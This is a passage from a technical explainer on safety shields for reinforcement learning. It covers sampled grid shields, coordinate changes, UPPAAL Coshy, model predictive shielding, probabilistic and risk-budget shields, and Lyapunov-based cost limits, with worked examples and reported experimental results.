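Brorholt and colleagues tested how often sampling misses a transition. They drew 100 million random states of the ball, simulated a random action from each, and checked whether the program had recorded the cell where the ball ended up. With three points per axis and cells no wider than 1, it had done so more than 99% of the time. A two-minute run contains 1,200 decisions, so an error rate of 1% would still mean about a dozen unrecorded transitions per run. Most of these do no harm because the ball lands in a cell that is also safe, and the caution built into the cells gives some protection against small errors in the transitions.

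The two errors can cancel out. One test system was an industrial converter that raises 10 volts to 15 and must keep the output within half a volt of its target. With fairly coarse cells and two sample points per axis, the program found a shield, and a million test runs produced no violation. With three or four points per axis on the same cells, it found no strategy that was safe from the starting state. The first shield existed only because the program had missed some of the transitions in its game. It still performed well because some of those transitions were possible from somewhere in the cell, but probably not from the states that the converter actually visits.

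### Nineteen minutes against 41 hours

To test a finished shield, Brorholt and colleagues let an agent choose actions at random and had the shield correct it for a million runs. They reasoned that a trained agent might behave safely most of the time by itself and so rarely put the shield to the test. These are some of their results for the ball:

| Cell width | Method | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
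| 0.02 | 2 points per axis | 1 min 50 s | violation found |
| 0.02 | 4 points per axis | 2 min 14 s | no violation in a million runs |
| 0.01 | 2 points per axis | 16 min 49 s | no violation in a million runs |
| 0.01 | 4 points per axis | 19 min | no violation in a million runs |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | starting state judged unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

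The first row shows that missed transitions are a real danger. Doubling the number of points per axis removed the observed violations and took only 24 seconds longer.

JuliaReach took about 130 times as long as sampling with four points on the same cells. It follows the motion in small time steps. With a step of 0.002, its sets grew so large that no safe strategy seemed to exist, and it also failed to find one with a cell width of 0.02. The shield it produced is largely the same as the sampled one but slightly more restrictive. The ball's equations of motion are linear, which favours JuliaReach, so the gap may be wider for more complicated machines. However, the 41-hour computation provides a proof, and a designer has to run it only once.

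### What a million clean runs prove

Suppose that runs are independent and each has an unknown probability $q$ of containing a violation. The probability of seeing no violation in $n$ runs is then $(1-q)^n$. A large $q$ would make this outcome very unlikely, so observing it gives an upper limit on $q$.

A two-sided interval with 99% confidence allows an error of 0.5% on each side. Its upper limit $U$ is the value at which a clean record would have a probability of exactly 0.5%:

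$$(1-U)^n = 0.005 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad U = 1 - 0.005^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 200}{n} \approx \frac{5.3}{n}$$

The approximation holds because $0.005^{1/n} = e^{-5.298/n}$, which is close to $1 - 5.298/n$ when $n$ is large. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) gives the same closed form for the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval called exact by statisticians because it uses the binomial distribution itself. A designer who only wants an upper limit can assign the whole 1% error probability to that side and get about $4.6/n$.

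For a million clean runs, $U$ is 0.0000053, so the probability that a run is safe is at least 99.9995%. Brorholt and colleagues report this figure for a cruise control system, an industrial oil pump and the converter. For the ball they report 99.9999%, which is too high because supporting it would take about 5.3 million clean runs.

The remaining risk may be acceptable, but a machine that did the equivalent of 1,000 two-minute runs a day could have about two violations a year and still be consistent with the test. A designer who wants a limit of one violation per million runs needs 5.3 million clean runs, and no number of runs brings the limit down to zero. Simulation can therefore support a chance constraint, but it can't prove that violations never happen.

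The interval also applies only to runs like the ones in the test, with the same starting states, the same simulator and the same way of choosing actions. A random agent wanders through many states, which makes it a good general test. A learner is more selective. If hits are expensive, it may learn to wait until the last moment at which the shield still lets it wait, and so spend much of its time at the edge of the winning region. An error there would affect the learner more than the random agent. It would be safer to repeat the test with policies from different stages of training. (Whether the simulator matches the real machine is a separate question.)

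### The shield during learning, or only afterwards

Brorholt and colleagues also compared agents that learned with a shield, agents that got one only after learning, and agents that had none. Penalties alone did not make the unshielded agents reliably safe, although those with small penalties had the lowest running costs.

Among the shielded agents, those that learned under the shield did better than those that got it afterwards. In a cruise control task that rewards staying close to the car in front, the agent that had the shield during learning reached an average cost of 6,912, which is 39% lower than the 11,371 for the agent that got it afterwards. An agent that learns without the shield can learn to rely on unsafe actions. When the shield then overrides those actions, the car ends up in situations that the agent's policy handles badly.

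Choosing the substitute actions more carefully helped only a little. The cost of 11,371 is for a shield that picks at random among the safe actions. Picking the safe action with the lowest cost, after 4,000 further training episodes, reduced the total to 10,768, but the shield intervened 29% more often. Following the agent's own ranking gave a total of 11,493.

### Choosing better coordinates

The ball needs small cells because its path in the plane of height and velocity is curved and the cells are rectangular. Every cell that the path crosses at an angle leads to several others, and the shield must be safe even in the worst of them. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) therefore change the state's coordinates before laying out the grid.

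Their simplest example is a point that circles a round obstacle and never touches it. On a coarse square grid, the cells around the obstacle overlap it and count as unsafe. Some states in the neighbouring cells lead into those, so the neighbours become unsafe too, and this continues until every cell in the grid is unsafe. In polar coordinates, the state is an angle and a distance from the centre. The distance never changes, so a point in a safe ring of cells stays in that ring, and the backward computation stops immediately.

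For the ball, the quantity that stays constant in flight is its energy. For a mass of 1, it is

$$E = 9.81\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2$$

With energy and velocity as coordinates, a grid of 650 cells is enough, compared with 520,000 in the original coordinates, and computing the shield takes 1.3 seconds instead of 19 minutes. The 19-minute figure comes from the 2023 experiments, which used a grid of 3.6 million cells, so the two comparisons have slightly different baselines, but the gain is very large either way.

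To find where a cell in the new coordinates leads, the program converts the cell's states back to height and velocity, simulates one period, and converts the results to the new coordinates. The 2024 paper proves that this preserves safety if the transitions are complete. If several original states share the same new coordinates, the program has to consider all of them, so a poor choice of coordinates can make the shield useless. For example, energy and height determine how fast the ball is moving but not whether it is going up or down, and using them makes every cell unsafe.

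Brorholt and colleagues knew of no useful constant for a pole balanced on a moving cart. Instead, they ran the backward computation for only three steps on a coarse grid, fitted a cubic curve through the middle of the region where both actions were allowed, and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve. This reduced the grid from 900 cells to 400, a much smaller reduction than for the ball.

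Better coordinates can also make a shield less restrictive. In a test with a satellite that collects rewards while avoiding obstacles, an agent earned 1.123 with no shield, 0.786 with a shield on the ordinary grid, and 1.499 with a shield in polar coordinates. The shield on the ordinary grid had blocked a large area around the central obstacle where flying straight ahead was safe.

### Uppaal Coshy

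The 2023 work required hand-written sampling code for each system. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automated this step in UPPAAL, an established program for modelling systems that depend on time. The user writes a model and a single query that names the safety rule, the variables to divide into cells and the number of cells for each. Coshy computes the shield, and UPPAAL can then train an agent under it.

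Because Coshy's automation can't reliably detect which parts of a model are random, it doesn't sample the random quantities systematically. It runs each simulation as many times as the user specifies and lets the simulator draw the outcomes, so it can also miss a transition by chance. If an outcome has a 1% chance, 20 runs from the same point will all miss it 82% of the time, although a neighbouring point may reveal it.

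Some of the user's choices also affect safety. A falling ball can exceed the speeds the grid covers, so the user must decide whether leaving the grid counts as safe. If not, the shield forbids hitting a fast-moving ball. The user can also leave a variable out of the grid to save cells, and Coshy then fixes it at its initial value. This is harmless if the variable only records the cost, but it can make the shield unsound if the variable affects the motion.

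Coshy also makes shields smaller. A shield stored cell by cell can be too large for the small computer inside a machine. Neighbouring cells usually permit the same actions, so an algorithm called CAAP merges those that do into larger boxes. It stores the result as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons that ends in a set of permitted actions. The smaller shield permits the same actions as the original. CAAP reduced the ball's 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 boxes in 53 seconds, and the converter's 136,800 cells to 571 boxes. With energy as a coordinate, Coshy needed 1,300 cells for the ball, which CAAP reduced to 79 boxes.

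In the worked example, an agent that cared only about cost learned never to hit the ball, and the ball died in all 10,000 test runs. After training under the shield, the agent used about 35 hits in two minutes, and none of 10,000 runs failed. UPPAAL's 99% interval for the probability of failure was 0 to 0.00053, exactly as the $5.3/n$ rule predicts. (The paper elsewhere puts the safety of its shields at "at least 99.47%" after the same number of clean runs, which is probably a misprint for 99.947%.)

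### Growth with dimension

None of these improvements removes the main obstacle, which is the number of dimensions. If the state has $k$ variables and the designer divides each into $m$ parts, the grid has

$$m^k$$

cells. With 100 parts per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells, four give 100 million and six give a trillion. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by $2^k$.

The number of simulations grows even faster, because every cell contains several sample points per axis. For the ball, 3.6 million cells with 16 points each and two actions required about 115 million simulations, which took 19 minutes. Six variables, each divided into 100 parts with four sample points per part, would require $400^6$ simulations for every action. At the same rate of roughly 100,000 simulations per second, each action would take about 1,300 years to simulate.

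A change of coordinates mostly makes $m$ smaller. CAAP reduces storage, but only after Coshy has computed the full grid. The most effective remedy, where possible, is to leave out variables that don't affect safety. The cart-pole system has four state variables, but whether the pole falls depends only on its angle and angular velocity, so a two-dimensional grid was enough. The oil pump had the most dimensions of the 2023 test systems, and its most thorough shield took 5 hours and 23 minutes to compute.

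### Checking only the state at hand

A grid covers every state in advance, including the many that the agent will never visit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) instead runs the simulator while the agent is acting and checks only the next state. The method requires a backup policy and a set of invariant states, from which that policy is known to stay safe forever. For a car, the backup policy could be to brake, and the invariant states could be those where the car is stopped in a safe place.

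Before each action, the shield simulates the agent's choice for one step and then the backup policy for up to $N$ steps. If the backup policy reaches an invariant state without a violation, the state after the agent's choice is recoverable, and the shield permits that choice. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action for this step. The shield checks again at the next step, so the agent regains control as soon as its choice passes.

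For the cart from the earlier sections, the backup policy is to brake, and the invariant states are those with speed 0. If the cart is at $(5,3)$ and the agent chooses to hold its speed, the cart would move to $(2,3)$. Braking from there leads to $(0,2)$ and then into the wall, so the shield brakes now instead, and the cart moves to $(3,2)$. The precomputed shield made the same decision, but this one doesn't need a table.

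The proof of safety is again an induction. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the shield permits the agent's action, the simulation has just shown that the next state is recoverable too. If the backup policy acts, the machine continues along a path already known to be safe. The agent therefore stays in recoverable states, whatever its own policy is. The proof assumes that the simulator is exact, that outcomes are not random, and that the agent starts in an invariant state.

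Each decision requires simulating at most $N$ steps of the backup policy. If the computer runs out of time, the shield can treat the next state as unrecoverable and let the backup policy act, which is still safe. Bastani's shield also suits changing surroundings, because it only needs the obstacles that the sensors currently detect. A precomputed shield for a car would need the position of every obstacle as part of the state, which makes $k$ very large.

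How permissive the shield is depends on how good its backup policy is. The safety game finds every state from which some policy can stay safe, but model predictive shielding counts a state as safe only if this particular backup policy succeeds from it within $N$ steps. For example, a car whose backup policy brakes gently must keep a longer distance than one whose backup policy brakes hard.

In Bastani's cart and pole experiment, the agent had to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians of upright. One version of the shield used only a controller that balances an almost upright pole. It was safe, but the cart hardly moved because the agent could never leave the small set of states the controller could handle. When Bastani added a recovery policy, trained by reinforcement learning to bring the pole back to those states, the cart travelled much further and the pole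 stayed within its limit.

In runs of 200 steps, the length used for training, the agent without a shield was also safe and travelled the furthest. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited were safe, while all of those visited by the shielded agent were. These results come from 100 random runs for each setting, too few to tell us much about rare failures. Bastani's method for computing the invariant states also requires polynomial equations, and those of the pole contain sines and cosines. He used a close polynomial approximation instead and acknowledges that the formal guarantee then no longer applies.

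Later versions relax some of the requirements. According to *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), a robust version handles random outcomes by simulating many possible futures, which makes its guarantee probabilistic. In a dynamic version, the shield looks for the way back to safety that earns the most reward, so its interventions disrupt the task less. Both still need a description of which states are safe.

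Two methods from 2026 learn parts that Bastani assumed were given. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) keeps the backup policy and the invariant states but learns the equations of motion from data. Its algorithm starts with a batch of random experience, before the shield begins checking actions. *RECREG* (2026) trains the backup policy alongside the agent's own policy, so the set of states that its shield accepts as safe is an estimate. This estimate can be wrong early in training, when the agent's policy is also at its worst.

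## What can a shield promise when outcomes are random?

If the cart's brakes can fail, the safety game keeps it parked, however rare the failures are. Suppose the brakes fail with probability 0.1 each time the cart uses them, and a failure leaves its speed unchanged. A slow cart far from the wall would then crash only after many failures in a row, which is extremely unlikely. A shield can account for this by computing how likely each action is to end in a crash and permitting the actions whose risk is small enough.

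### The least possible risk

Let $x_h(s)$ be the lowest probability of a violation within the next $h$ steps that any policy can achieve from state $s$. In a forbidden state it is 1. In every other state, $x_0(s) = 0$ and

$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s')$$

This is dynamic programming, which solves the problem for short horizons first and reuses the answers for longer ones. The sum for a single action is the risk of that action if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

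A moving cart is safest when it brakes. At $(0,1)$ it has to stop immediately, so its least crash probability is 0.1. At $(1,1)$ it crashes only if the brakes fail twice, which has probability 0.01. At $(1,2)$ a failure causes a crash at once, and a success takes the cart to $(0,1)$, where a risk of 0.1 remains:

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$$

At $(2,2)$, a brake failure takes the cart to $(0,2)$, where even working brakes can't save it, and a success takes it to $(1,1)$. The total risk is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$.

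The horizon has to be long enough to include the steps on which a crash can happen. A braking cart at $(2,2)$ cannot crash on its first step, so $x_1 = 0$. Over two steps the risk is 0.1, and over three or more it is 0.109.

The simplest probabilistic shield uses an absolute threshold $\varepsilon$ and permits every action whose risk over the horizon is at most $\varepsilon$. With a threshold of 0.15 and a long enough horizon, it treats the cart as follows:

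| State | Risk of braking | Risk of holding | Risk of accelerating | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,1)$ | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | brake |
| $(1,1)$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | brake, hold |
| $(3,1)$ | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.19 | brake, hold |
| $(4,1)$ | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.109 | all three |
| $(2,2)$ | 0.109 | 1 | 1 | brake |
| $(1,2)$ | 0.19 | 1 | 1 | none |

The cart can now move, but an unlucky outcome can leave it in a state where no action meets the threshold. For example, the shield permits braking at $(3,2)$ because the risk is only about 0.02, but if the brakes fail, the cart ends up at $(1,2)$, which is such a state. The designer therefore has to add a fallback rule, such as TempestPy's, which allows the least risky actions.

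### A threshold relative to the safest action

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoided this problem by comparing each action with the safest one in the same state. Writing $R(s,a)$ for the risk of an action, their $\delta$-shield permits $a$ if

$$\delta \cdot R(s,a) \;\le\; \min_b R(s,b)$$

If $\delta$ is 1, the shield permits only the safest actions, and if $\delta$ is 0, it blocks nothing. At 0.5, it permits actions up to twice as risky as the safest. The shield always permits the safest action, so the agent always has an action available.

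The rule has a drawback when one action carries no risk. A parked cart can stay parked with a risk of zero, and no positive risk is a multiple of zero. For every $\delta$ above 0, the shield therefore keeps the cart parked, just as the safety game does.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man with a lookahead of ten steps. They first estimated how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. They left the dots that the player collects out of the model, which cut it from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$ for one maze. That was still too many to handle at once, so they computed the shield separately for each decision and each ghost. The computation took between 10 minutes and five and a half hours, depending on the maze.

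In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 4% of its games over 300 training episodes without the shield and 84% with it. With two ghosts, the shield raised the share of games won from 4% to 40%, and with three, from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts, neither agent won a game, although the shielded one scored more. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop several ghosts from surrounding the player. In a second test, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse without hitting other forklifts. Shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%.

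These results show that a shield can make early training far less wasteful, but they don't establish a limit on the total risk. If the shielded agent stopped making progress, the software lowered $\delta$ and permitted more actions. Jansen and colleagues also warn that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation very likely, even if the shield permitted each one. They considered judging each action by the worst the agent could do afterwards. This would give a guarantee but could leave the agent with no permitted action.

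### A drone in the wind

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates how tolerating a small risk can help. In its example, a drone delivers a package in a grid with buildings. Each cell has its own wind direction, and at every step the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone that way. The shields had a horizon of 20 steps and used absolute thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

The agent without a shield learned the shortest route, through a narrow gap where a collision was fairly likely. With a threshold of 0, which allowed no risk, the agent flew all the way around the building and received less reward. The agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 flew between the buildings but stayed slightly further from the walls. They learned faster and received more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of 0. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations during training.

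### How permitted risks add up

The shield applies the threshold again at every step, so a threshold of 0.05 does not guarantee that at most 5% of flights end in a collision.

Suppose the cart starts one cell from the wall and earns a reward each time it drives up to the wall and stops. A worker then pushes it back one cell, and it can try again. Accelerating at $(1,0)$ leads to $(0,1)$, where the brakes fail with probability 0.1. This is below the threshold of 0.15, so the shield permits it. After a successful stop, the cart is back where it started, and the shield permits another attempt. Over ten attempts, the probability of a crash is

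$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Each decision was correct by the shield's own rule, which requires only that the agent still be able to behave safely. An agent that parked for good after its first successful stop would face no further risk, and its total risk would be 0.1. But this agent keeps choosing to take further risks instead.

The overview article discusses this with a similar example, in which a policy meets the overall limit only if it uses a risky action at most once. A shield could permit the action every time, only if the agent hasn't used it before, or never. The third option can leave the agent with no permitted actions in other environments. The second keeps the agent within the limit, but it penalizes the agent for past risks that did no harm and is hard to compute. The article therefore chooses the first, even though the agent may then exceed the limit. The shield in *Adaptive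 Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which works with estimated probabilities, also ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable.

One simple fix is to divide the total allowed risk among the steps. *RECREG* proves that if the risks allowed at successive steps add up to at most $\varepsilon$, and the backup policy is safe enough at the start, the risk of the whole run stays within $\varepsilon$. The proof sums the risks of the separate steps. But an equal division can be very restrictive. If the cart had to split a total risk of 0.15 equally over ten approaches, each could carry a risk of only 0.015, and the shield would forbid them all.

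### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

The shield from the safety game makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every limit on acceptable risk strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield has both properties.

Their example begins with a random step that takes the agent left or right, each with probability 0.5. On either side, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that is certain to cause a violation. The limit on the total probability of a violation is 0.5.

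A policy that chooses the harmful action only on the left causes a violation in half of all runs, which is within the limit. A shield that never interferes with safe policies must therefore permit that action on the left. A policy that chooses it only on the right is also within the limit, so the shield must permit it there too.

A third policy chooses the harmful action on both sides. If chance takes the agent left, the shield receives the same history and proposed action as it did with the first policy, so it must let the action through. If chance takes the agent right, the same reasoning applies with the second policy. The third policy therefore runs without interference and causes a violation every time. If the shield blocks the harmful action on either side to prevent this, it interferes with a safe policy.

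To extend the proof to another limit $\nu$, let $x$ be the smaller of $\nu/2$ and $(1-\nu)/2$. Add an earlier random step that causes a violation with probability $\nu - x$, leads to the fork with probability $2x$, and otherwise ends safely. If $f$ is the probability of a violation at the fork, the total is

$$\nu - x + 2xf$$

This is at most $\nu$ exactly when $f$ is at most 0.5, so the original argument applies.

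More memory would not help, because the theorem already allows the shield to use the full history. The difficulty is that the limit applies to all the runs a policy could produce, but the shield has access to only one of them. This doesn't matter when the limit is zero, because any chance of a violation on one branch breaks the limit, whatever the agent would have done on the other.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and gradually built shields

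A shield therefore has to assume something about the runs that didn't happen. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible in them. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken compared with the safest policy, weighting each addition by the probability of reaching that point. If the next choice would push the total over the limit, the shield replaces that choice with one of the safest actions.

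For the cart with a limit of 0.15, the first approach adds 0.1, and the second adds 0.09 because the cart reaches it with probability 0.9. The total would be 0.19, so the shield blocks the second approach. In the example with two sides, however, the harmful action adds only 0.5 on either side, and the shield permits both. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it cannot guarantee that a policy stays within the limit.

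The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other runs and permits a risky choice only after the agent has been careful enough to make up for it. This guarantees that every policy stays within the limit. In the two-sided example, the shield blocks the harmful action on both sides, although permitting that action on one side would be safe.

Some shields between these extremes guarantee the limit but could not permit one more policy without losing that guarantee. Heck and colleagues call them saturated and prove that they always exist. There are usually many, so the designer has to choose which freedom the agent gets. One shield might permit the harmful action only on the left, another only on the right, and a third might let the agent take it with probability 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right.

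Heck and colleagues use the agent's behaviour to make that decision. Their program starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of choices the agent has proposed, each with the history that led to it. For each choice, it computes the highest probability of a violation that any policy could reach if the shield also permitted that choice. If the result is within the limit, the program adds the choice to the shield. The order matters because once the shield permits the harmful action on the left, it can no longer permit it on the right.

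The program can also build the shield while the agent is running. It blocks a new risky choice the first time and, if the check succeeds, permits it from the next episode onwards. Updating the shield during the episode would be unsafe. Suppose chance sends the agent left or right, and a harmful action is available on both sides. The program would then permit the harmful action only on the side the agent had reached. Each updated shield would be safe by itself, but an agent that always chose the harmful action would cause a violation every time.

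Heck and colleagues compared the shields in a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone delivery tasks, and a power management task in which the battery must not run out too early. They ran each shield with a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent, and one that acted at random. They also tested a version of the $\delta$-shield that limits the difference in risk instead of the ratio. The table below shows some of the results for the greedy agent. Each cell gives the probability of a violation, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

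| Task and risk limit | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Difference-based $\delta$-shield | Built while running | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 2% | 10% / 20% | 10% / 20% |
| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0% / 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 4.7% / 84% | 5% / 85% |
| Smaller drone task, 20% | 24% | 0% / 21% | 24% / 100% | 16% / 54% | 20% / 66% |
| Larger drone task, 20% | 91.2% | 0% / 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 19.7% / 73% | 20% / 74% |

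The gradually built shields stayed within the limit and permitted more actions than the zero-risk shield. The $\delta$-shield often permitted either every action or almost no risky ones. In the larger drone task, it did better than the gradually built shields on both measures, but nothing guaranteed this in advance. The original ratio-based version behaved exactly like the zero-risk shield, because every task had a policy with no risk.

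The two simple shields were less useful. The pessimistic shield allowed almost nothing beyond the safest actions. In the larger drone task, the optimistic shield let the random agent cause a violation with probability 0.78, although the limit was 0.2.

Building a permissive shield took about 40,000 steps of data in most cases. The shields used less than 500 megabytes of memory, and the slowest handled about 700 decisions per second. Memoryless shields were often much more restrictive, although they worked well for power management. All the agents had fixed policies, so the experiments don't show how these shields affect learning. A learner also proposes new choices as its policy changes, and the shield at first blocks each new risky one.

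### Making the agent divide its own risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, obtain a strict limit by requiring more from the agent. The agent carries a risk budget $q$, the highest probability of a violation it may still incur. At the start, $q$ equals the overall limit $p$. Whenever the agent acts, it must also declare a new budget $q'(s')$ for every state that could come next. For an action $a$, the declaration has to satisfy

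$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q'(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad q'(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

where $\beta(s')$ is the lowest probability of ever having a violation from $s'$, or a close upper bound on it. The first condition stops the agent from giving out more risk than it has. The second ensures that it can keep to the budget it has declared.

With these rules, the cart can't repeat its approaches indefinitely. Suppose $p$ is 0.15. On the first approach, the brakes fail with probability 0.1, and a crash has $\beta = 1$, so the agent must reserve 0.1 of its budget for that outcome. This leaves 0.05 for the successful outcome, which has probability 0.9, so the new budget after a successful stop is

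$$\frac{0.15 - 0.1 \times 1}{0.9} \approx 0.056$$

A second approach carries a risk of 0.1, which would push the total risk above the limit of 0.15. The agent can still attempt it with a probability of about 0.56 and otherwise stay parked permanently, so that the total risk is exactly 0.15. The shield permits such mixtures because the best policy within a risk limit may have to choose at random.

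The limit holds because the average budget across all possible runs starts at $p$ and, by the first condition, never rises. A run that reaches a forbidden state has a budget of 1 there, so if more than a fraction $p$ of the runs reached such a state, the average would exceed $p$. The argument applies to every policy that follows the rules, including an untrained one.

The method also loses little or no reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if $\beta$ is exact, the best policy under the shield is the best of all policies that meet the limit. If an upper bound replaces $\beta$, the reward approaches that optimum as the bound gets tighter, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below $p$. A value below $\beta$ could give the agent a budget that no policy can keep to. Ordinary dynamic programming approaches $\beta$ from below, so the method uses interval iteration, a variant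 that also computes an upper bound.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, whose shields receive only the history and the current choice. Here, the agent in the two-sided example must divide its budget between the sides before the random step. It can assign 1 to one side and 0 to the other, but not 1 to both. By declaring this division, the agent gives the shield information about the run that doesn't happen, which the history and current choice don't contain.

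One drawback is that the agent has to learn how to divide its budget, so the designer can't simply put the shield around an existing policy. The state gains a continuous variable and each action gains a set of declared budgets, which can slow learning. The designer must also know the transition probabilities of everything that affects safety. The limit applies to each episode separately, so an agent that uses its full allowance of 0.01 in each of 1,000 training episodes will cause about ten violations on average.

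In experiments on grid worlds, a data-buffering task and Pac-Man, with limits between 0.001 and 0.05, the shielded agent met the limit throughout training. The Pac-Man model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The agent used PPO, a common algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. It learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield in most tasks, and much more slowly in two worlds where the direct route led towards lava and it had to find a safer one. It earned more reward than two methods that learn to respect a cost limit from experience, but those methods didn't have the transition probabilities.

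*ProSh* (2025) adapts the idea to agents without a known model by learning an estimate of the lowest achievable risk. Its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is, which is a particular problem early in training. Its theory covers only environments where each action has one possible outcome.

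## How do Lyapunov functions keep a learner within a cost limit?

Probabilistic shields need transition probabilities, or good estimates of them. A learner without these may still have a baseline policy that meets its cost limit. One method uses Lyapunov functions, which come from the mathematical study of stability, to determine how far the learner can depart from that policy without exceeding the limit.

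### Stability in control theory

A swinging pendulum with friction eventually hangs still. An engineer can prove this without solving the equations of motion, by showing that the pendulum's energy is zero at rest, positive otherwise, and lower after every time step. In general, a function $V$ of the state proves that a system settles at a desired state $s^*$ if

$$V(s^*) = 0, \qquad V(s) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(s_{t+1}) < V(s_t) \ \text{ whenever } s \text{ and } s_t \text{ differ from } s^*$$

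Control engineers call $V$ a Lyapunov function. Kushwaha and Biron (2026) point out in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* that showing a function never rises doesn't prove that the system settles. For example, a pendulum without friction keeps its energy constant and swings forever.

The same function can prove safety. A system that starts with $V(s) \le k$ can never reach a state where $V$ is larger than $k$. If none of the states with $V(s) \le k$ are forbidden, the system stays safe.

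Perkins and Barto brought this idea to reinforcement learning in 2002. They used Lyapunov functions to design several controllers and let the agent learn only when to switch between them. The guarantee held however the agent switched, so it covered even an untrained agent. In 2017, Berkenkamp and co-authors used a Lyapunov function to keep a learner in a safe region while it learned a model of the dynamics.

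### From stability to a cost limit

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use Lyapunov functions for a different purpose. They apply them to CMDPs, where $\xi$ is again the limit on expected total cost. Let $c(s)$ be the cost of a visit to state $s$, and suppose that every episode ends after a bounded number of steps. Their Lyapunov function $L$ is never negative and is zero once the episode has ended. A policy $\pi$ respects it if

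$$c(s) + \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, L(s') \;\le\; L(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

and the limit holds at the start:

$$L(s_0) \le \xi$$

We can think of $L(s)$ as the cost allowance for the rest of the episode. It must cover the cost of the current state plus the average value of $L$ at the next state. $L$ may rise during a single episode, for example after an unlucky outcome, but at each step it must fall on average by at least the cost just incurred.

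For example, suppose the cart with unreliable brakes always brakes, and a crash costs 1 and ends the episode. Then $L$ can be the crash probability calculated earlier, such as 0.19 at $(1,2)$. It satisfies the first condition exactly, because each state's crash probability is the average of the crash probabilities of the states that may come next.

To see why the conditions limit the total cost, rearrange the first one for step $t$:

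$$c(s_t) \le L(s_t) - \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[L(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t\right]$$

Now take the average over all possible runs and add up the steps until the episode ends at time $\tau$. Each intermediate value of $L$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} c(s_t)\right] \;\le\; L(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[L(s_\tau)\right] \;=\; L(s_0) \;\le\; \xi$$

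The last value is zero because the episode is over. The argument holds for every policy that satisfies the condition, so a learner can change its policy any number of times, as long as it checks each new version against a valid $L$.

### Spending what the baseline leaves over

To construct $L$, Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy $\pi_B$ that meets the limit. Let $D_B(s)$ be the baseline's expected future cost from state $s$. $D_B$ is already a valid choice of $L$, but it leaves little room for improvement. A new policy could not have a higher expected future cost than the baseline from any state, even if the baseline's cost is below the limit.

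They therefore add an auxiliary cost $\varepsilon(s) \ge 0$, a fictitious charge for each step of the baseline:

$$L(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \big(c(s_t) + \varepsilon(s_t)\big) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

If the charge is the same in every state, $L(s_0)$ equals the baseline's expected cost plus $\varepsilon$ times its expected number of steps. Setting this equal to the limit uses the whole budget:

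$$\varepsilon = \frac{\xi - D_B(s_0)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_B}[\tau]}$$

For example, suppose the limit is 0.5, the baseline's expected cost is 0.2, and its episodes last ten steps on average. Spreading the unused 0.3 over ten steps gives $\varepsilon = 0.03$ per step. The baseline doesn't actually incur this added cost, so a new policy can use the allowance.

The charge can also vary by state. Chow and colleagues compute the charges with the largest sum over all states, reasoning that larger charges permit more policies. The solution puts the entire unused budget in the state that the baseline visits least. If the baseline visits that state only 0.01 times per episode on average, the charge there is $0.3/0.01 = 30$, and it is zero everywhere else. The agent then gets extra freedom only in a state it rarely visits. A constant charge seems more useful, and their deep-learning algorithms use one.

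### A separate rule for each state

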